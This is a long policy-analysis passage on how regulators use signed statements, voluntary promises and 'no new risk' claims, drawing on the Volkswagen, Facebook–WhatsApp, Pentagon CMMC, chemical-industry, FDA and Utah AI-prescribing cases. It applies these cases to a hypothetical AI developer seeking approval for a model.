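The EPA ran some laboratory tests of its own on new cars, but more tests of that kind would not have helped. A Volkswagen with the software was about as likely to pass as a car that met the emissions rules, so a pass had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The road test was much better evidence because the software could not detect it.

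After the team published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. In May 2015 California's air regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference. After a year of questions, Volkswagen now risked losing the next year's sales, and on 3 September 2015 it admitted what it had done.

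In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and to plead guilty to three crimes, including importing goods by means of false statements. Two employees went to prison in the United States. The company has put its total costs worldwide at more than €30 billion.

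Few attestations carry a penalty as large as Volkswagen's €30 billion, and it still did not deter the company. If the fraud was worth €2 billion to Volkswagen, that penalty would have deterred it only if the company had put its chance of getting caught above about 7 per cent. For years, the official test gave it little reason to think the chance was that high.

### Facebook's statement about WhatsApp

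In 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion and needed permission from the European Commission, which reviews large mergers. One concern was whether Facebook could combine its own user data with WhatsApp's. Facebook stated in its application that it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically, and repeated this when officials asked. Companies that file such an application must sign a declaration that it is true and complete. The Commission cleared the merger in October 2014 without conditions.

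The problem came to light in August 2016, when WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, announced new terms of service that allowed for linking its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission investigated and concluded that this matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information. Facebook said the errors were not intentional.

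The fine was well under 1 per cent of the $19 billion that Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp. The law allowed up to 1 per cent of the company's yearly turnover for each of two offences, and the Commission set the fine lower partly because Facebook had cooperated. A company that wanted a merger of that size would hardly have noticed the fine, although it might have worried about its reputation with the officials who would judge its next merger.

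The merger clearance also remained in force. European law lets the Commission revoke a clearance that it based on incorrect information from one of the companies, but the Commission said that it had not relied on Facebook's statement alone. In 2014 it had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had found no serious harm to competition in that case either, so the episode doesn't show that a false statement won approval for the merger. When officials can't check a statement, they can sensibly do what the Commission did and ask whether they would make the same decision if it were false.

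Facebook's claim was hard to check because it was about something the company said it could not do. An outsider can prove that a company has an ability by demonstrating it, but somebody has to look at the company's systems and talk to its engineers to be confident that it lacks one.

### The Pentagon's contractors

The Pentagon has relied on signed statements from far more companies. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, reports that the Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive but unclassified information on their own computers. Since 2016 it has required companies that handle such information to meet 110 security requirements, which they accepted when they signed their contracts.

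In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the rules. In a separate set of assessments at about that time, none of the contractors was fully compliant, even though they knew about the rules and wanted to comply.

From late 2020, many contractors also had to assess themselves and report a score to a government database. A perfect score is 110. A company loses points for each requirement it has not met, and more for the important ones, so its score can fall as low as −203. A senior company official now has to affirm each year that the company complies.

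Some of these scores were badly wrong. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, mention a $4.6 million settlement over inflated scores. That case involved MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that reported a score of 104 in 2021. According to the Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in 2022 that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until almost a year later, after the government had subpoenaed it. In a second case, settled for $875,000, the government accused a research body at Georgia Tech of reporting a score of 98 that did not describe any system it used for the work. Whistleblowers brought both cases to light, so these errors may be much worse than typical ones.

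A company can also report a false score without anyone in charge meaning to lie. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit organisation that accredits outside assessors for the Pentagon, had to meet the same 110 requirements. In its response to a government consultation, it admitted that its self-assessments had "lacked the necessary rigor" of the later outside ones (The Cyber AB, 2026). It blamed a conflict of interest, because computer staff assess their own work and their bosses may see each gap as a failure. The organisation has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but its admission is more believable because it makes the organisation look bad.

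Contractors have doubts about their scores too. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance help. The average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share of contractors that were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89 to 65 per cent. Some may have started to check more carefully because outside assessments were coming. An average of 51 also means that many contractors are telling the government they do not meet all the rules. Those admissions are probably more reliable than the perfect scores, since a contractor gains little by understating its security.

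### The move to outside assessors, and the pause

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023) explains that the department announced in 2019 that it was developing the programme to move away from a "self-attestation" model. Officials simplified the programme in 2021 after complaints about its cost and complexity, and completed the main rule in 2024. The programme has three levels.

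| Level | What the company handles | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The company, every year, against 15 requirements |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The company or, for defence-related information, an approved outside assessor, every three years, against 110 requirements |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | Government assessors, every three years, against 134 requirements |

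At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. The outside assessors at level 2 are private firms that the contractor hires, so they are not strictly independent, but they have less reason than the contractor's own staff to overlook a gap.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the levels in phases. Phase one began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase two was due on 10 November 2026 and would have made outside assessment a routine condition for contracts involving defence-related information. On 13 July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended phase two and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme.

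Officials gave two main reasons for the change, the cost to small businesses and a lack of enough assessors to meet the November deadline (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). Industry executives had warned that the cost was pushing small suppliers out of military work (Stone, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, 2026).

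The cost of assessments and the shortage of assessors were both real problems. The department put the price of an outside assessment at about $105,000 and had estimated that roughly 76,000 companies would need one, for a total of about $8 billion every three years, not counting the cost of fixing whatever the assessors find. By August 2026, after roughly a year and a half of assessments, about 2,000 contractors had certificates. At that average pace, certifying the rest would have taken more than half a century. The Cyber AB replied that the number of assessors was growing quickly and would be sufficient by the end of 2028. GAO had warned in March that the department had not planned for a shortage.

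In September, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, argued more broadly that complying with rules is not the same as being secure, and that an assessment captures only one moment while attacks never stop (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is a fair criticism of the 110 requirements and of infrequent checks. But it applies at least as strongly to self-assessment, which uses the same requirements and also captures one moment, so it doesn't explain why the department kept self-assessment and suspended the other kind.

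The pause makes mistakes harder to catch. MeriTalk reports that in one survey, 63 per cent of contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had hired outside help to prepare, and presumably most thought they were ready. If more than a third of such well-prepared companies failed the first time, the error rate is probably higher among companies that nobody has assessed.

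Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its consultation, and that over half supported the pause. He acknowledged that the department still had to answer the assessors' question about how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules. In the meantime, it planned to rely on self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments. The Pentagon still depends on self-attestation for most contractors, seven years after it set out to replace it. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by 27 October.

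### Why governments keep asking for signatures

Governments have good reasons to use signed statements despite these cases. A signature costs almost nothing, takes no time and needs no assessors, so a rule that depends on it can apply to 200,000 companies at once. If a government requires a check on every company but can't carry out all the checks, the result may be a long queue, a stream of exemptions or, as at the Pentagon, a suspension.

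A company that signs a false statement can also be held liable for the statement itself. Matching two sets of accounts did not break merger law, so the Commission would have had nothing to punish if Facebook had never made a statement about it. MORSECORP's poor security would have been a breach of contract in any case, but the false score helped turn it into a fraud case. The False Claims Act, the American law that applies to such cases, lets the government recover three times its losses. It also gives employees who report a false claim a share of the money, which raises the chance of detection without the government having to hire inspectors.

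The same law partly solves the problem of signers who sincerely believe a false statement. Fuentes and colleagues explain that it covers "reckless disregard" and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge, so an executive who signs without checking is also at risk. They argue that the Pentagon's pause therefore increases the legal danger for contractors, who no longer have an outsider's report to cite if someone accuses them of fraud. They are lawyers who advise contractors on this risk, but their reasoning is sound, and it suggests that some companies will still pay for an outside assessment voluntarily.

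The Cyber AB responds that the Pentagon had this law all along and contractors still reported false scores. That is true, though nobody knows how many more would have done so without it. Liability also works slowly. It took MORSECORP more than two years to correct its score and the government about four to reach a settlement, and any information that hackers stole in that time could not be taken back. Punishing companies afterward can make them more careful about what they sign, but it is a poor substitute for checking products that can do serious harm within weeks.

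### What an AI developer can truthfully sign

A signed statement is useful only if the person signing it can know whether it is true. The statement officials would most like to have about Alder's model Heron does not meet this condition.

| What Alder might sign | Can Alder know it? | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Only these 46 people have had access to Heron's weights" | Yes, if it keeps complete records | Compare the list with access logs and interview staff |
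| "No outsider has copied the weights" | Not for certain, since a skilled thief may leave no trace | Look for signs of theft, though finding none does not prove the claim |
| "These are all the hacking tests we ran, including those we abandoned" | Yes | Compare the list with records of computer use and ask the testers |
| "The version on sale is the one we tested" | Yes | Compare digital fingerprints of the model's files and settings |
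| "Heron cannot write a working attack on a hospital" | No, only that it has not done so in tests | Keep trying, since one success disproves the claim but no number of failures proves it |
| "Heron is safe" | No | No check is possible until somebody defines "safe" |

The statement about tests may be the most valuable, because if Alder has to sign a complete list, it can't omit a bad result without signing something false. The word "all" is essential because without it, Alder could mislead officials by leaving something out, as the robotaxi company Cruise did when it failed to tell regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

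The other statements also need careful wording. Alder cannot know that nobody has stolen the weights, but it can sign a statement that it searched for signs of theft in specified ways on specified dates and found none. A statement that the version on sale is the one Alder tested must cover the model's weights and the filters and instructions around it. For example, a fingerprint of the weights alone could not have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they shared an underlying model.

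The claim that Heron cannot write a working attack resembles Facebook's claim that it could not match accounts, but is even harder to rely on. Facebook's engineers knew what their systems could do, whereas Alder's engineers may honestly believe that Heron lacks an ability until a user finds a prompt that elicits it a month after launch. At most, the threat of punishment might have made them test for longer before they signed.

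"Heron is safe" is a judgement, and a wrong judgement is hard to punish because laws against false statements often exempt honest mistakes. California's law for frontier AI developers, for example, exempts a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Adding "to the best of our knowledge" makes the statement easier to defend, but then it describes only what the signer believes.

Officials can instead ask for signed statements of fact about how Alder reached its judgement. There is a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which since 2002 has required chief executives of companies listed in America to certify that they have reviewed the financial report, know of no false statement in it, and have evaluated the controls meant to catch errors. Alder's chief executive could similarly sign that she had read the full test results, that the head of safety had recommended the launch,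 and that the company had attached every written objection from its staff. If the safety team thought Heron was dangerous, she could not easily sign all three statements honestly. But Alder could get around the last one by discouraging staff from putting objections in writing, so employees would also need a way to contact officials directly.

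## Promises about future conduct

Alder can only make commitments about its conduct after the launch. If a customer reports a serious jailbreak of Heron next spring, Alder may fix it overnight or argue about it for a month, and nobody can truthfully sign a statement today saying which it will do. Officials therefore cannot learn how Alder will behave from signed statements, even if they are all completely honest.

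### What a promise changes

A company's promise about its future conduct provides almost no evidence about its product. A company with a dangerous model can promise to report jailbreaks within 48 hours as easily as a company with a safe one, so the promise hardly changes *p*, the chance that Heron is dangerous.

A promise about future conduct can affect *D*, the net loss from allowing Heron if it is dangerous. Early warnings, for example, might let hospitals protect themselves. Suppose that Alder's promise would halve *D* if Alder kept it. Without the promise, *D* is 20 times *B*, the loss from wrongly blocking Heron, and officials can allow Heron only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 21. With *D* halved, the limit rises to 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. But if there is only an even chance that Alder will keep its promise, the expected *D* is 15 times *B*, and the limit is 1 in 16, or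 about 6 per cent.

To estimate that chance, officials should again look at how Alder has handled bad news, because a promise to report trouble is easy to keep when there is none. Once criminals are using Heron against hospitals, Alder could lose its best-selling product by keeping the promise.

### What makes a promise credible

Officials can make a promise more credible in the same way they can discourage false statements, by raising the penalty for a breach or the chance that someone proves it.

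A specific promise is easier to verify, because even two people who distrust each other can agree on whether the company kept it. A deadline also helps, because without one a company that has done nothing can always say the work is still under way. Verification also requires an observer outside the company who can see what it does and would not be embarrassed to find a breach.

Fines and lost business raise the penalty for breaking a promise, and officials can raise it further by granting a permission that lapses unless the company shows it has kept its promise. With an ordinary permission, officials who suspect a breach have to collect proof, reach a decision and perhaps defend it in court, while customers complain about losing a product they depend on. If the permission expires by itself, delay hurts the company instead. Lutnick can restore the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic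 breaks its commitments, but he has to decide to do so because his clearance doesn't lapse automatically.

For an example of a promise that lacks all of this, take one that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, when they agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. A company could point to almost anything as proof, including a pay rise. Alder could make a checkable version:

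> From 1 March, Alder's head of safety may stop the release of any new version of Heron by written notice. Alder will send the government every such notice, and any decision to overrule one, within two working days. An auditor chosen by the government will inspect the safety team's records every three months. Alder will pay $20 million for each version it releases in breach of these terms. Its permission to offer Heron ends on 1 September unless the auditor has confirmed in writing that Alder has kept these terms.

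The new version is also narrower. Alder could keep every term and still understaff the safety team, or appoint a head of safety who never objects to anything. Precise promises tend to have this weakness, so officials have to choose carefully which conduct to specify.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find faults, sharing information about dangers, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

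The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company had therefore promised nothing about a new model that was slightly less powerful than a rival's best. The September text changed the point of comparison to the company's own best model. Neither text made anyone responsible for checking.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before that cutoff, scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent.

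The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they agreed to let its testers examine their models.

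A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the points for protecting weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

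Some of the high scores are also unimpressive. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they also do in their advertising. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that made neither got full marks.

The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 44.6 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

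Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 per cent. Vague wording was one of the main reasons for their disagreements. The rate of disagreement may be the most useful figure for anyone drafting a promise, because an official would struggle to prove a breach in court if two careful people with the same rubric disagree about a quarter of the time.

The promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to explain in it the point at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

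The 20 companies had promised to publish a framework by a set date, so anybody could see who was late. About a dozen had published one by March 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February and said an updated version would follow within three months. It took about six, and xAI was not penalized. The promise not to release a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

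### The chemical industry's promise

Older industries have made similar promises, and some of those promises have lasted long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member company had to adopt.

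The programme's six codes contained more than 100 practices but set no limit on pollution. One code asked for continuing reductions in waste, which a company could technically achieve by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and did not need an outsider to verify it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far companies can punish each other.

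King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of those companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

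Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, so that test had little ability to detect an effect. They were cautious about concluding that the programme had made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

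Without the comparison, the programme would have looked like a success, because the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. The association could have cited that fall as proof that its members had kept their promise. A promise by AI companies to improve their safeguards could also look effective when it isn't, because safeguards may be improving across the industry anyway.

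King and Lenox accept that members may have improved more slowly because they reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were and leave them with less to improve. The programme may also have worked better for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it had reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. That would make sense, because an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, while emissions mostly harm other people. An AI developer likewise has selfish reasons to keep a promise to protect its model weights, and fewer to keep a promise to delay a launch.

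When a whole industry makes a promise, each company also has an incentive to let others do the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A company that does less than promised therefore bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, and membership can hide that it is doing worse than the rest.

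The American nuclear industry set up a similar body, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox say the backing of a government regulator may explain the difference. The industry body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle (2002). Later in the decade, the industry's trade association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct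 role in improving the programme.

Certification brought in auditors to check the promise, but it did not make the wording more specific. The auditors check whether a company has a proper system for managing safety and pollution and whether it follows that system, so a plant can pass without cutting its emissions by any particular amount.

### Drugs that go on sale before the final trial

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases. The maker shows an early sign that the drug works, such as shrinking tumours, and promises to run a confirmatory trial afterwards to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, or the company does not run it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

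Many of these trials run late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Once a drug is on sale, the company has little reason to hurry, since the trial's results might end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial, where they might not get the drug, if their doctor can prescribe it.

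Liu and colleagues (2024) studied cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. There were 46 approvals, counting each use of a drug separately. After more than five years, 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024). In 19 cases the drug had not improved survival or quality of life, and in seven there were still no results, according to Maestro Database's (2024) summary of the paper.

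The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the approvals (63 per cent) to regular ones. Only 20 had shown that patients lived longer or better, so at least nine became permanent without the proof that the promise had seemed to offer. The agency had often accepted another indirect measure instead, such as how long a tumour took to start growing again. Some of those drugs may help patients, but the trials did not establish that they do.

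Another 22 per cent of the approvals ended in withdrawal. The time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for the earliest approvals to 3.6 years for the latest, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Part of that drop arises because the study followed later approvals for less time. It could count a withdrawal ten years after approval for a drug approved in 2013, but it followed drugs approved in 2017 for only about six years. Liu told RAPS (2024), a news service for regulatory professionals, that even finished trials often left considerable doubt about whether a drug worked and for which use.

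When a company resists, withdrawal can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA must set conditions for the trial, which can include a target completion date, and companies have to report on their progress about every six months. Failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is now an offence in itself. Congress also simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug. An FDA spokesperson told the AP that this would let the agency act more quickly (Medical Xpress, 2024).

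These changes set a better deadline for the promise and improve how it is monitored. But the permission still doesn't lapse automatically if a company misses its date. The drug stays on sale until officials decide to act, and they have to face patients who believe it is helping them.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a different arrangement, in which a company first gets a small permission and must earn a larger one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that tests an AI product under a contract. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of an AI that prescribes acne medication to adults.

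Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI then chooses from a list of treatments that people have approved in advance. It can prescribe only treatments for the skin, such as creams, and the pilot does not cover severe acne.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
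| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample, afterwards | None reported |

Before moving to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). ABC News, relying on the company's blog post, reported that two physicians check each prescription in the first stage and that one reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead mentions one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third.

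The two targets differ in how informative they are. Suppose physicians would agree with 96 per cent of the AI's choices, which is about the rate Nolla reports from earlier cases. The AI would then have a 79 per cent chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. An AI whose true rate was 90 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance. The better system is therefore about 14 times as likely to pass, so a pass is strong evidence by the standard of the tests considered so far.

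A clean record on serious harm is much weaker evidence. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 200 would still have a 61 per cent chance of seriously harming none of its first 100 patients. Even 600 patients without a serious adverse event would not rule out a rate of about one in 200. That much evidence may be enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would not be enough for a more dangerous drug.

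These calculations assume that the physicians judge independently, but a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve it out of habit. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The state mostly sees what the company sends it. Zach Boyd, who runs the state office, told KSL that the monthly reports cover such things as the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The contract does allow outside auditors whom the office has vetted.

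The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the safety plan in Nolla's proposal binding. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape legal liability for physical harm, and it may not suggest in advertisements that Utah endorses its product. The permission covers only what the proposal describes and ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it.

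Under an earlier Utah contract, a company that breaks its promises can lose its protection from state enforcement. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic test an AI that renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the state's *Draft Agreement* with Doctronic (2026), if the company breaks an obligation and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement "shall be nullified" and the ordinary rules apply again. The state can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and neither step requires officials to prove that a patient was harmed.

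After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. The state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. The absence of incidents is therefore little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The two sides had also agreed to collect less data at first than planned, and more later. That may have been sensible, but it shows that a developer can scale back even a detailed promise if the observer agrees.

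In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. It asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement, as TechTarget reported. The office replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. Boyd said that board members helped to develop the acne pilot. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether Nolla's system was a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

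Officials could widen access to Heron in similar steps, but they would learn less from each one. If an acne treatment irritates people's skin, some of the first 600 patients will probably notice. Heron's first 600 customers, like those in the GPT-5.6 preview, would be organisations that officials trust not to misuse it, so misuse would be unlikely to show up at that stage. The decision to widen access again would have to depend on something else, such as how well Heron withstood hired attackers who were really trying to break it.

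### Whether promises turn into law

A serious argument for voluntary promises is that passing a law takes years, and in the meantime a promise gives companies a standard to work towards and critics a standard to hold them to. King and Lenox describe how this could work without formal penalties, as companies embarrass members that lag behind, share methods that work, and gradually come to see the promised conduct as normal. A legislature can then require what most of the industry already does.

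California's law for frontier developers, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to publish and follow a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a similar document. Many companies had already written a framework by the time these rules arrived, so companies could hardly claim that writing one was impossible.

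It is less clear that the promises caused the laws. The same concerns led governments to seek both, and California might have legislated without the promises. Lawmakers also took up a promise that was already fairly concrete. "Protecting children", another phrase from the White House list, would have been much harder to turn into a legal duty because lawmakers would first have had to decide what it meant.

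Promises can also delay legislation, because a politician who believes a company is already taking significant action has less reason to pass a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create this illusion when the company has changed nothing. The chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it still wanted to keep outsiders from intervening when it created Responsible Care.

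Even if the defence is right, it is a reason to ask companies for promises, but not to relax the conditions for a release when they make them. If criminals use Heron to attack a hospital next month, a law that copies Alder's promise in three years will come too late to protect it.

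## Claims that a product adds no new risk

Alder's comparison of Heron with a free, downloadable model is an example of a common claim, "others can already do this."

A company that claims its product adds no new risk may mean that the product is safe because it resembles an older one that has done little harm. Makers of medical devices mostly argue this way. AI developers more often mean that their product makes no difference, because something equally dangerous will stay available whatever officials decide.

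The second argument can be very powerful. Suppose criminals could do 90 per cent of the same damage with a free model. *D*, the net harm of allowing Heron if it is dangerous, then falls from 20 times *B* to twice *B*, and the highest chance of danger at which officials could reasonably allow Heron rises from 1 in 21 to 1 in 3.

A claim that a product adds no new risk needs checking because it usually assumes that the older product is acceptable, that the comparison covers the abilities that matter, and that small increases in risk do not add up. American regulators have relied on all three assumptions for medical products for half a century, and the effects on patients provide evidence of how well they hold.

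### Devices cleared by comparison

Under the 510(k) route, the maker of a medical device notifies the FDA before selling it and argues that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already sold, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs significantly, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but laboratory tests are often enough. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, are supposed to go through premarket approval, a stricter process that requires clinical testing.

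The original predicates were devices already on sale when the system began in 1976. Expert panels sorted them into risk classes by type, but nobody assessed the individual devices. In 1990 Congress let makers use predicates that had been cleared by comparison with earlier devices. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA had requested, concluded that clearance "was not a determination that the cleared device was safe or effective". The institute advised replacing the clearance process. It did not believe there was a public-health crisis, partly because doctors' long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them, but it found the data on how devices performed after sale too poor to be of much use. The FDA and the industry disagreed with the advice, according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011).

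The law professor Ralph Hall defended the route before a Senate committee. He also advised a coalition of companies with an interest in it. *A Critical Balance* (Hall, 2011) pointed out that the panels had considered the safety of each type of device, and that the FDA could ban a device, demand more data or move a whole type to the stricter process. The FDA does have these powers, but they help only if officials notice a problem and act on it. For example, a device that the FDA has removed from the market cannot serve as a predicate, but one that its maker recalled voluntarily can, so a maker could win clearance by showing that its device is as good as one that failed.

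### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The FDA put hip implants with a metal ball and a metal socket in its highest risk class, but for decades it let manufacturers use the comparison route for them. In July 2008 it cleared one of these implants, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical study. Two months later Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the implant needed repeat surgery unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent of patients with it needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the ASR XL worldwide that year.

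*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR hip implant back more than five decades through 95 devices, following its predicates (the older devices it was compared with) and their predicates. The 95 included 52 versions of the socket and 15 of the ball and its sleeve. Makers may compare parts of a device with parts of older ones, but this cannot show how the parts will behave together in a patient. In the ASR implants, the two metal surfaces wore against each other and released tiny particles into patients' blood.

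There was much better evidence about the ASR XL at the time than its resemblance to older designs. DePuy had introduced a sister implant in 2003, and both versions reached European patients through a similar claim of equivalence, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. By 2007, a year before the American clearance, the Australian registry was reporting high rates of repeat surgery for the sister implant, as *Framing the failure of medical implants* recounts. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hip replacements.

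### What recall counts can show

A single bad implant does not prove that the 510(k) route is bad. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined all 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71 per cent) had come through the 510(k) route, 21 (19 per cent) had premarket approval, and eight were exempt from review. The study concluded that the system needed reform.

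Critics replied that these recall figures should be compared with the number of devices each route handles, because a route that handles most devices will account for most recalls even if it works well. According to the Institute of Medicine, about a third of devices entering the market came through the 510(k) route, 67 per cent were exempt and 1 per cent had premarket approval. Devices with premarket approval were therefore heavily over-represented among the recalls.

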